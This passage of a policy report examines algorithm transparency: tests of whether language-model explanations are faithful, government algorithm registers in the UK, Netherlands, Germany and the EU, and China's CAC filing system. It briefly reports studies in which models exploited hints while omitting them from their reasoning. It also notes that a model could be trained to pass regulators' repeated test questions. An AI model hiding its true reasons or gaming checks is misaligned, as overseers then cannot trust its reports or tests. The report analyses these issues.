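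*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection to tests that change the input and compare the results. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and even removing a comma can change the result. A model that seems to follow a hint may therefore have switched answers by chance, which would leave it with nothing to acknowledge. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, and the model acknowledges the hint in 48 of the other 80. Its measured acknowledgment rate is 48%, but its rate among the answers the hint changed is 60%. Young used settings that reduce random variation, but a trivial change in wording can still have an effect. Chance seems unlikely to account for most of the omissions, since one model had an acknowledgment rate of nearly 90% on the same test.

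An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning which leaves things out may still reveal a lot about dangerous behaviour. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an explanation that looks thorough may not be accurate. And when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

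An examiner could adapt the hint test for a lender that uses a language model. She would submit the same application with and without one fact, such as a foreign place of birth, and repeat each version many times to allow for random variation. If the refusal rate changed and the refusal letters did not mention the birthplace, she would have evidence that the letters omitted a real reason. The test would cover only the facts she thought to vary, and a language model can respond to almost anything in an application, including the applicant's writing style.

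## What do public registers of government algorithms contain?

An examiner can run a test like that only if she knows that the organisation uses an algorithm. Public registers are supposed to list the algorithms that government uses, along with each one's purpose, its data and the people responsible for it. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato report in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that the Global Partnership on AI had counted 69 active registers worldwide by 2024. Canada launched its first federal register in November 2025, according to Pi, Li and Singh's *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

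Assessing a register requires separate evidence on which algorithms it covers and what its entries contain. A register with thousands of entries could still omit the fraud model that people most need to know about, and one that listed every algorithm could give little beyond the names. A single entry is a good place to start examining content.

### One entry, field by field

The Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) is software that predicts whether more harm will follow an incident of domestic abuse within a year. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, two forces in southern England, published DARAT's ATRS record on 14 October 2022, while still developing the tool. The record has a short overview for the public (Tier 1) and a much longer set of fields on ownership, design, oversight, data and risks (Tier 2).

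Hampshire and Thames Valley Police explain in the overview that a supervising officer would see DARAT's risk grade when deciding how seriously to treat a case. The forces might also use it to identify serial perpetrators to discuss with other agencies. They say nobody uses it to make decisions yet. The ownership fields list the chief inspector in charge, the outside data scientist who leads the work, and her company, so a journalist would know whom to ask.

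The description fields define three grades of risk. An incident is high risk if a serious offence follows, medium if some other domestic offence does, and standard if none does. The forces tested their existing method, a 27-question form called DASH, against these definitions and found that it graded 46.83% of incidents correctly. An early version of DARAT graded about 67% correctly, 20 percentage points more, and was nearly three times as sensitive to the worst outcomes.

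The comparison favours DARAT somewhat, because nobody designed DASH to predict these outcomes. The forces also don't give the rate behind "nearly three times", the figure a victim would care about most. DARAT catches almost 30% of the cases that end in serious harm if DASH catches 10%, and almost 90% if DASH catches 30%.

The forces write that an officer will make the decision after consulting DARAT. They expect to require stronger evidence from an officer who wants to lower the tool's grade than from one who wants to raise it. They had not yet designed officer training or an appeals procedure.

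The data fields are more informative. The developers used incidents from March 2017 to March 2020, with two earlier years for background and one later year for outcomes. The inputs include weapons, earlier offences, warnings on file and missing-person reports. A campaign group could learn that one of the two planned models takes account of a victim's own history as a suspect, including in drugs cases, and could ask why. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so the group could not tell from the list of inputs how much this history counts. The forces also say they will withhold details that would help people manipulate the result.

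A list of 46 risks follows. Pi and colleagues call them "risk factors", meaning ways the tool itself could go wrong, not warning signs of future violence. Each has a planned remedy. Some are carefully considered. For example, a suspect who spends the following year in prison can't reoffend at home, so the data would wrongly record him as low risk. The forces plan to obtain prison records and remove such cases. Other items could apply to any software project. Delays in importing data appear twice, and one item uses a spam filter as its example. For biased data, the forces promise to examine the problem while tuning the model, and they report no results by sex, ethnicity or any other group.

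The fields for the description and date of an impact assessment contain only "N/A". The forces say their data protection assessment is ongoing and promise an equality assessment and an algorithmic assessment before they use the tool, DARAT. They had also taken it to a data ethics committee three times.

Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that the forces had not added the assessments or any update on the tool. The researchers learned that DARAT was on hold from a report by Amnesty International UK, not from the register. In May 2026 the record still described the tool as in development. The forces may not have broken their promise, since they had to provide the assessments only if they were going to use DARAT, and they seem to have stopped before that point. But readers can't tell from the record whether the tool has been shelved or is about to be used.

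The rules on updating do little to prevent this. Organisations must revise a record after a substantive change, but they decide what is substantive and have no deadline. The official guidance gives as examples a pilot that goes into full use, new data, and a change in the process around the tool, but not a project that stops.

In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained that the ATRS is not mandatory for the police, who are operationally independent of government. At that time the register held only two police records, DARAT's and one for an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions by West Midlands Police. DARAT's record is incomplete and out of date, but it is still more than most British forces had published.

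### How many algorithms have an entry?

The Dutch national register has grown quickly since its launch in December 2022. It listed about 160 algorithms in August 2023, according to Janssen's Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (2023). By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website. Some of the growth came from Amsterdam merging its own register into the national one in January 2025. The interior ministry wants 1,600 entries in 2026, but it could meet that target while many important algorithms remained unlisted.

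The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 government organisations, which together reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these systems were in the public register, or 22 according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024).

Most of the other 411 systems did not need an entry at the time. National policy called for "impactful" AI systems to be in the register by the end of 2025, more than a year after the audit, and the AI Act's duty to register high-risk systems would take effect later still. About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text. Of the 433, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and 5 had an unknown status, which leaves 120 in use. The register covered 18% of the systems in use if all 22 registered systems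 were in use, and less if some were experiments.

A better measure would be how many of the systems with serious consequences for people are registered. The organisations put 30 of their systems in the AI Act's high-risk category, so the 5% would be much less worrying if the 22 registered systems included most of these. But the auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category to avoid the Act's stricter rules. Playing down a system's risk also weakens the case for registering it. The auditors relied on the organisations' own lists without checking whether they were correct or complete, and left out military and national security systems.

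Later evidence suggests that the gap was real. Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025) reports that the Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress in registering AI systems was still insufficient. According to Peljto and colleagues, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing when Nieuwenhuizen studied the system in *Algorithm Registers* (2025).

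The United Kingdom launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) as a voluntary scheme in November 2021, and its register held fewer than ten records in 2022. In February 2024 the government made the ATRS mandatory for central departments and certain other public bodies, such as agencies that work at arm's length from ministers. Pi and colleagues counted roughly 80 records by 2025. The requirement probably caused much of this increase, though departments were also adopting more algorithms.

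Eighty records aren't enough to judge how complete the British register is without a count of the tools that belong in it. The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Some records describe tools outside this requirement, such as a chatbot that answers science department staff's questions about personnel matters.

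No outside body checks British records, and a department that fails to publish a record for a tool can still use it without penalty. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries. The government has since made registration compulsory but has not added reviews or penalties. In China, a company that fails to file can lose permission to launch its service.

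Even a rising number of entries doesn't show which algorithms are missing. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first two city registers in September 2020. The scholars Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen examined them in 2022 and found, according to Peljto and colleagues, that the cities had listed "a set of largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI" and excluded sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Cath and Jansen regard these choices as political. Amsterdam's entries have since moved to the national register, so the finding may not describe what the city discloses today.

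A city might register its least controversial algorithms first without intending to hide the others. The owner of a parking system has less to lose than the owner of a fraud model and can probably write the entry faster. The omissions affect readers the same way whether or not they are deliberate. If a city uses 20 algorithms and registers the 15 least controversial, its 75% coverage looks respectable, but somebody investigating unfair treatment of welfare claimants would find nothing relevant in the register.

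Germany has no mandatory federal register. The closest equivalent is the voluntary Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), or MaKI, which the federal government opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. In May 2026, Peljto and colleagues found 115 active systems there, plus 205 that agencies were planning or winding down. The researchers judge that MaKI, though presented as a central transparency register, mainly helps public bodies find and reuse each other's software. That purpose would also explain why so many entries describe systems not yet in use.

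### What do the entries leave out?

An outsider judging whether an algorithm treats people fairly would first look for a fundamental rights assessment, in which an organisation examines how the system could affect matters such as privacy and equal treatment. Peljto and colleagues report that only 5% of the Dutch entries in Nieuwenhuizen's study included one. (The Court of Audit's 5% is a different figure, the share of AI systems that had an entry at all.) Many registered algorithms are simple and may not need a full assessment, so it would be unreasonable to expect one in every entry. But Nieuwenhuizen concludes that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful.

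Janssen's student audit of the early Dutch register found that 54.86% of all fields were empty. The field for the rights assessment was empty in 88.89% of entries, and the field describing its results was empty in 98.29%. The thesis mentions about 160 entries, but these percentages exactly match a dataset of 117, which suggests that Janssen analysed a smaller or earlier download. Of those 117 entries, 13 would have had something in the rights assessment field and two would have had a description of the results.

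The supplier's name was also missing in 98.29% of entries, but some of these blanks are harmless because an authority that built its own algorithm has no supplier to name. The thesis reports that on average only 15% of certain fields, such as dates and web addresses, were correct, but it appears to count blanks as errors. For web addresses, 104 of 117 entries had none and 10 had a valid one, which gives a score of 8.55% even though 10 of the 13 addresses supplied were valid. The main problem was therefore missing information rather than wrong information. The thesis is also inconsistent about readability, since about a third of the text is hard to read according to its summary and about two-thirds according to its analysis.

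These figures come from a bachelor's thesis about a register in its first year, so they are a poor guide to the 1,300 entries of 2026. The government doesn't yet seem sure how good those entries are, and the interior ministry has asked the central government's audit service to investigate how consistently organisations fill them in.

In 2023, organisations sent their entries to the Dutch register in a spreadsheet, which the register's staff looked over before publishing. That could catch obvious mistakes, though one entry was marked "false" for use of the national population register and then explained that the algorithm did use it. The staff could not have established from a spreadsheet whether an official really reviews each decision, as an entry might state. Janssen argues that an official who approves every parking fine the software proposes has reviewed the fines only in name.

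Peljto and colleagues more systematically audited two German sites, MaKI and Plattform Lernende Systeme. The latter lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry. They made checklists from the goals in Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and compared them with what any visitor could see on each site. For each item, they recorded whether the site met it fully, partly or not at all, or whether an outsider could not tell.

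Both sites covered basic facts reasonably well, such as a system's purpose and the institution behind it. They did much worse on risk. MaKI gives each system a risk category but doesn't explain how it was determined. It also has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and the site gave no reason. Plattform Lernende Systeme publishes no risk information at all. Neither site generally gives details of the training data or how developers tested the system.

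The researchers caution against adding up their checklist items into a score, because a missing logo would count as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. The audit also adopts Lorenz's view of what a register should contain, and it measured the second site against a purpose it never had. The findings on MaKI are more important because MaKI is presented as the government's transparency register.

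Registers lack some information because organisations are not asked to provide it. The Dutch publication standard has no separate field for training data, only a general text field headed "data", in which an organisation may describe the records the algorithm learned from, the records it now processes, or both. For example, an agency might train a fraud model on old investigations. If inspectors used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, the model may have learned to do the same, but its entry could truthfully list "income and address" as its data without revealing this history.

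The template from Eurocities, a network of European cities, comes closer to what an auditor would want. It requires a description of the training data, separate from the data in daily use, and has an optional field for known biases and how the city compensates for them. But cities use the template voluntarily, and every answer is free text. Neither template has a place to attach a model card, a standard technical summary of a model's purpose and performance. Attaching one would let experts see the detail without burdening other readers, much as participants in the BritainThinks study wanted.

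### The European database of high-risk systems

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a public EU database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Pi and colleagues note that no register in Europe currently covers private-sector AI, so the database would include some systems that national registers omit, such as those used by private lenders.

The database was still unavailable when Peljto and colleagues did their audit in 2026. Even a working database could stay largely empty until December 2027, because the duty to register depends on the high-risk classification, which has been postponed.

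The EU database will also have a closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities may consult. Article 49(4) requires organisations to register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control there. If a police force in the EU adopted a tool like DARAT, its entry would probably go in that section. Two British forces chose to publish entries on DARAT, so readers can object to its use of victims' records. People in the EU might not find out that a similar tool existed unless a national register also listed it.

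A closed section can still help a regulator, who may learn more from a confidential entry than from one written for the public. It doesn't help outsiders, such as the academic researchers who found the gaps in the DARAT record, or Amnesty, which reported that the tool was on hold. The systems listed there are among those most likely to harm people who have little power to complain, such as asylum seekers.

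The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out other systems. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 give linear and logistic regression, two common ways of calculating a score from a set of facts, as examples of methods that are not AI. A fixed formula for ranking welfare claimants could greatly affect their lives and still not belong in the database. Similarly, according to the DARAT record, police forces apply arbitrary cut-off scores to the 27 answers on the DASH form, and these can decide who gets protection. The British standard covers simple tools of this kind, and about one in ten of the tools registered under it follows fixed rules.

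### Why is the information missing?

Governments can add a missing field by changing the template, but they need enforcement when officials ignore an existing field. Neither remedy would help where the law permits secrecy. The table groups the main gaps by cause. It also includes cases where no duty exists, which are easily confused with non-compliance.

| What is missing | Cause |
|---|---|
| A separate account of training data in Dutch entries | Template: there is no field for it |
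| Technical summaries in Dutch and Eurocities entries | Template: there is nowhere to attach them |
| Data protection assessments on MaKI | No duty to publish: the fields exist but participation is voluntary |
| DARAT's assessments and current status | No duty to publish: the police are outside the British requirement |
| A UK department's tool that is in scope and not exempt | Non-compliance with policy, without a penalty |
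| "Impactful" Dutch AI systems still unregistered after 2025 | Non-compliance with policy, unless an exception applies |
| Police and migration systems in the EU database | Lawful secrecy |
| Full details of some Dutch regulators' algorithms | Secrecy to protect inspections |

Non-compliance in the strict sense is hard to document, largely because governments have imposed few binding duties. Officials who leave a field blank in a voluntary register may have done poor work, but they have not broken a rule. The Dutch Algorithm Register's website has announced a future legal duty of transparency, but Pi and colleagues still class the Dutch system as voluntary in 2026.

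Agencies often have a good reason to keep algorithms secret. The Dutch competition regulator, the ACM, uses algorithms to supervise markets and says it can't fully disclose all of them without compromising that work, Digital Government reports. A company that knew exactly which price patterns trigger an investigation could avoid those patterns, just as participants in the Nairobi experiment changed their phone use once they saw the scoring rule. The ACM still publishes its most important algorithms, and it says that joining the register prompted it to update its internal list.

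The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* sets out exemptions based on the reasoning in freedom of information law. The organisation that wants to withhold information applies the exemptions itself. If a tool has no public record, an outsider can't tell whether a department lawfully exempted it or forgot to publish a record.

Blank fields create the same uncertainty inside an entry. On MaKI, an empty box for a data protection assessment could mean that the agency skipped one the GDPR required, that it didn't need one, or that it did one and kept it private. Only the first breaks the law, because the GDPR doesn't oblige agencies to publish their assessments. A 2025 survey of 34 registers in the EU, by Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana, recommends that organisations explain any missing information instead of leaving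 the field empty. With even a one-sentence explanation, a regulator or journalist would know which blanks to pursue.

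## What does China's filing system collect, and what does it publish?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) collects far more information about algorithms than it publishes. A company describes its algorithm to the regulator, attaches a risk assessment and writes a separate text for the public. The system targets private companies, whereas the British and Dutch registers cover public bodies. It began with the algorithm filing in 2022. The large-model filing, for generative AI that the public can use, followed in 2023 and includes tests by the authorities.

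### Who has to file

The 2022 rules are named after recommendation algorithms, but they also cover algorithms that generate content, rank items, search or filter information, and assign jobs such as food deliveries (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to Chinese AI rules). They probably don't cover a bank's credit-scoring model, because they concern services that send information to internet users.

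A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", terms the rules don't define. Pi and colleagues report that in practice the duty applies to every AI service open to the Chinese public, including services developed abroad. In July 2026, Cyberspace Beijing's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) listed Apple Intelligence among newly filed services that run on phones.

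Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, the company must file within ten working days of starting the service. It must report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 if it closes the service. The British register has no such deadlines.

### What the form asks for

*What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, goes through the CAC's 2022 user manual field by field. The company first gives its name, address, licence and number of monthly users. It then describes the product, how people reach it and what each function does, in fewer than 500 Chinese characters per function.

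One part of the form covers the algorithm. The company enters the algorithm's type, name, version and launch date, describes it in up to 200 characters, and picks its area of use from a menu. It answers yes or no to whether the inputs include biometric data and whether they include identity information. It also uploads two files of up to 20 megabytes each: a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Pi and colleagues add that the company must name the person responsible for the algorithm and prove that this person works there.

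Accounts differ on whether companies must report their training data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read the manual as requiring companies to name every open-source and in-house data set they used and say where the data came from. Pekingnology describes this part of the filing as optional. Pi and colleagues, writing in late 2025, list data sources among the information companies must submit, so the CAC may have become stricter.

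The self-assessment is potentially the most useful document in the file. The CAC provides seven templates for different types of algorithm. All of them ask about risks and users' rights, but the other requirements vary. A company that dispatches couriers must evaluate the algorithm's decisions, one that ranks or recommends content must describe how it keeps that content diverse, and one that offers generative AI must cover the security of its model and data. The self-assessments are confidential, and Sheehan and Du say they could range from cursory to comprehensive.

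| Information | What the CAC receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the company, product and algorithm; type; purpose; filing number | All of it | All of it |
| How the algorithm works | A short description, plus fields on its "strategy" | A short text written by the company |
| Training data sets and their sources | A list, though possibly an optional one in 2022 | Nothing |
| Use of biometric or identity data | Yes or no | Nothing |
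| Monthly users, controls over personalisation, protection of minors | All of it | Nothing |
| Security self-assessment | The full report | Nothing |
| Source code | Apparently nothing | Nothing |

The last row contradicts the common belief that filing gave the Chinese state the companies' code. Sheehan and Du found no request for code in the manual, and they say further reporting supports this. The manual doesn't show every page of the form, so it isn't conclusive on its own, but the documents that Pi and colleagues list for both filing procedures don't include code either. Some people concluded that the state had the code after the CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022. The BBC's headline said that Chinese internet giants had handed "algorithm data" to the government, and Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear how much of their software they had revealed in private.

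The authorities can request more information than the filing form collects. Article 19 of the 2023 rules on generative AI lets them require a provider to explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithm mechanisms, as Pi (2024) notes in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*. A regulator with specific suspicions could learn a lot this way if it knew what to ask.

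### What appears in public

The first published filings were usually one page long, with six short answers. Weibo, a Chinese social network, has a "hot search" list of trending topics that can bring an event to national attention. According to its published filing, the algorithm adds "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

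Suppose two topics each have a combined popularity of 100. If one has a coefficient of 1.2 and the other 0.8, they score 120 and 80, so the coefficient alone determines which ranks higher. But the published formula doesn't show how Weibo calculates the coefficient. It might reflect how many readers commented, or give extra weight to certain accounts, and the formula would be accurate either way. The formula also doesn't show whether staff sometimes add or remove topics by hand.

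Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published a fuller entry, which Pekingnology translated. Douyin says its algorithm uses a person's device, location and behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares, to estimate how likely they are to interact with a video. The algorithm then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms" before recommending anything. To keep people from seeing only what they already like, it includes some content from categories they seldom watch and adds one random item each time the app fetches recommendations.

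The claim about random items is more useful than anything in Weibo's formula, because an outsider could test it with automated accounts like the ones researchers used to audit TikTok. The rest is hard to check because "intervention" is very vague and Douyin doesn't rank the factors, which Article 27 of the DSA would require it to do in Europe.

Finding an entry has recently become easier. Pi and colleagues complained in 2025 that the CAC released entries in batches of Word documents, which researchers had to download and combine. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced its algorithm filing website with a single system for algorithms, generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain services, according to its launch notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The technology site IT Home reported in *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026) that the public can search the system by company name, filing name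 or filing number. This helps people looking for a particular app, but comparing every algorithm that sets couriers' delivery times would require a search by type or purpose, which IT Home does not mention.

### The second filing for generative AI

On paper, the 2023 rules changed little. Article 17 tells providers of generative AI to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. In practice the authorities built a much tougher procedure alongside the old one. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how it worked from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A typical case went like this:

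1. The company completed the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality.
2. It submitted a longer security self-assessment, its agreement with users, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data, a list of keywords that the service blocks, and a set of test questions.
3. It created test accounts so that the provincial internet regulator could try the model before launch.
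4. If the authorities didn't like the answers, the company adjusted the model and they tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the authorities were satisfied, they accepted the filing and published it.

The test accounts matter most for oversight. The keyword list and test questions are the company's own description of its safeguards, but with a test account, an official can ask different questions and find out whether the safeguards work. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot test the lender's model in this way.

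If the authorities ask the same questions in every round, though, a company can train its model to answer those questions without fixing its answers to similar ones. Bit Wise's sources did not say how much the questions change.

Much of the procedure is informal. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part with local officials. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start the process or wait for the CAC to contact them. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not identify them.

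In 2025 a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, made the procedure somewhat more formal. It requires controls throughout a service's life, including training-data audits, output monitoring and risk management after launch. Pi and colleagues say it is now the benchmark for the large-model filing, although the CAC had already issued technical guidance on the documents. Companies therefore have a clearer idea of what to prepare. Outsiders cannot learn from the standard what officials do with the test accounts.

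Apps that use someone else's model also have a lighter procedure. The company registers the app with its local internet regulator and relies on the model developer's filing. This partly addresses a problem Pi had raised about the 2023 rules, which made app makers answerable for training data and design choices they had no access to.

*企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), an article by two Chinese lawyers on AI filings, describes a company that added a question-and-answer feature using a model already filed with regulators and assumed it had nothing more to do. Local regulators told it to complete the procedure for its own product. According to Zhu and Lü, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not normally require a new large-model filing, but substantial retraining may. The authorities have not published a threshold for how much retraining counts as substantial.

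### Registration or licensing?

Bit Wise quotes two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether the state just keeps a list of AI services or decides which ones the public can use. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators have treated the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe and secure.

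The text of the rules supports Zhang's view, since a company can hardly need a licence if it may file ten working days after launch. The treatment of chatbots supports Sheehan's view, because a company that never satisfies the authorities can't launch. That has the same effect as a refusal, even though, as one of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out, a company can't really fail the large-model filing because it can always adjust its model and try again.

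The large-model filing is therefore effectively a licence, at least as it worked in 2024, while the ordinary algorithm filing is closer to registration. Pi and colleagues describe the whole system as pre-market approval, but that doesn't quite fit their own comparison of the two procedures, which describes the review of an ordinary algorithm filing as a procedural check.

Zhang's description also fits the lighter procedure for apps, which is growing faster. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the large-model filing and 224 apps completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's latest announcement of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Most new entries therefore reached the public without a full review of their own, although the models behind them had been through one.

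Enforcement has become stricter too. Unfiled services risk removal, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and missing filings were among its first targets. Zhu and Lü report that the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products by July. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many services had failed to file.

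### What the totals reveal

Entries with little detail can still be informative when combined. Pi and colleagues combined the CAC's published lists and found 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities by November 2025. Of these entities, 76% had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing with 14. Together, these five had 105 entries, less than 2% of the total.

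Pi and colleagues conclude that most participants are small. That is likely, but the number of entries is a poor measure of size or importance. DeepSeek, whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two. The first appeared in a list from June 2024, so anyone watching the lists could have seen seven months earlier that the company was preparing something, but not how good the model was.

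Nearly 88% of the entries on the lists were for generative AI, and 67.3%, or about 3,900, were for services offered directly to users. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), only 748 services had completed the large-model filing by the end of 2025, and another 435 apps had registered. These counts aren't directly comparable, since one service can use several algorithms, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many generative AI products had been through only the easier procedure.

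The 2024 totals for the newer procedures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the April 2026 totals from Zhu and Lü, and the October totals from the CAC.

| Date | Services with a large-model filing | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

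In the first four months of 2026, about 30 services a month completed the large-model filing and 24 apps a month registered. Over the next six months, these rates rose to about 63 filings and 71 registrations a month. The increase coincided with the enforcement campaign, which may have led companies that had ignored the rules to comply. Companies were also launching more AI products, so the campaign probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

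Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Local governments like to advertise such figures, and some pay companies to register algorithms. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered up to one million yuan for each one registered. This gives a company there a reason to file two algorithms where it might otherwise have filed one, so a rising total partly reflects the subsidy.

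The totals don't show how many companies the authorities turned away, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The others had not necessarily been rejected. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, then about 56% of the other models had completed the filing, and some developers of the remaining models may not have applied either.

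### What users get

The 2022 rules also require services to describe the basic logic of their recommendations to users, let them switch personalisation off, and give an explanation when an algorithm harms a user's legitimate interests. The switch is probably more useful to most people than the description, because someone who dislikes what Douyin infers about her can use it without understanding how the recommendations work.

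In 2025, after a CAC campaign about platform algorithms, Douyin and the delivery company Meituan published longer general explanations. Experiments elsewhere give little reason to expect many Douyin viewers to read them. Hardly any of Blendle's news readers opened even a one-line explanation. Meituan's couriers have more at stake, because a dispatch algorithm affects which orders they get. A good test would be whether couriers who had read the explanation could better predict which orders they would receive, or won disputes over late deliveries more often. Page views and surveys about whether the text seemed clear would not measure either outcome.

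The CAC now also requires generative AI services to display the name of the filed model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users can check that the number is genuine in the new search system. This helps them avoid services that have evaded the rules, but they can't learn from it how often the model is wrong. Some may take an official number as a sign of quality, much as people in experiments trusted empty explanations.

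### How much can the CAC check?

The least understood part of the system is what happens to the documents after a company submits them. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify technical claims, or whether they have enough staff to do so. Sheehan and Du mention a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and plain language to make themselves understood to CAC officials. They also argue that a regulator has to start somewhere, and that a basic file on each important algorithm shows officials what they don't know, so they can demand more later. The CAC has since demanded more, expanding the 2022 form within a few years into a procedure with live tests.

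The workload has also grown. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering reserving the thorough review for riskier models. It had accepted fewer than 200 services in total by then, but in September and October 2026 alone it accepted 133, more than two a day. It may have hired more testers, relied more on outside agencies or shortened its reviews, and the published figures are consistent with all three.

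It is also unclear how far the tests go beyond controlling what a model says. The CAC has not published what it tests, but every insider Bit Wise interviewed said that content security came first. The 2023 rules require chatbots' output to represent "core socialist values", and the keyword list and test questions are well suited to enforcing that. The self-assessment templates are broader. They cover bias, manipulation and users' autonomy for recommendation systems, and national security and misinformation as well as harmful outputs for generative AI. A company may therefore have to write about manipulation without anyone testing for it.

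Tests that look for forbidden answers are also better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 questions. A tester who asks 1,000 questions at random has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The same model would give such answers every day in a service with a million users. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with companies after launch. That contact could catch some of these failures, but only if users or the company report them.

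The CAC is still extending the system. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review of AI policy by the law firm Merits & Tree. Chambers reports that companion services must undergo a security assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. The announcement for September and October listed one companion service among the 133 services that had completed the large-model filing.

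All these procedures apply only to services open to the public in China. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a powerful model, test it and use it for its own research without a large-model filing, and the CAC may not see the model until the developer wants to launch it.

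## Have oversight bodies been able to use what is disclosed?

Dutch oversight authorities and watchdogs did not find their country's algorithm register useful, but filling it in seems to have made some agencies examine their own systems more closely. These findings come from Nieuwenhuizen's interviews with 27 people at public bodies that publish entries, oversight authorities and watchdogs, and from her analysis of 33 policy documents. She concludes that the register is "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the agencies, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

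Slides from an earlier stage of the research, *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), give some of the reasons. In the 20 interviews done by then, interviewees complained that the register had no legal basis, no clear goal and no intended audience, and that nobody checked it. One recalled that the original aim was to let citizens verify that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The aim had since become "more transparency", and the interviewee could no longer say what information an entry needed to achieve that.

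People also wanted different things from the register. One said that just knowing whether algorithms were running would help with tracking risks. Another wanted to know how a system is built and maintained, and what checks it includes. A short public entry can show that an algorithm exists, but anyone who wants to know about its checks will probably need the agency's internal documents.

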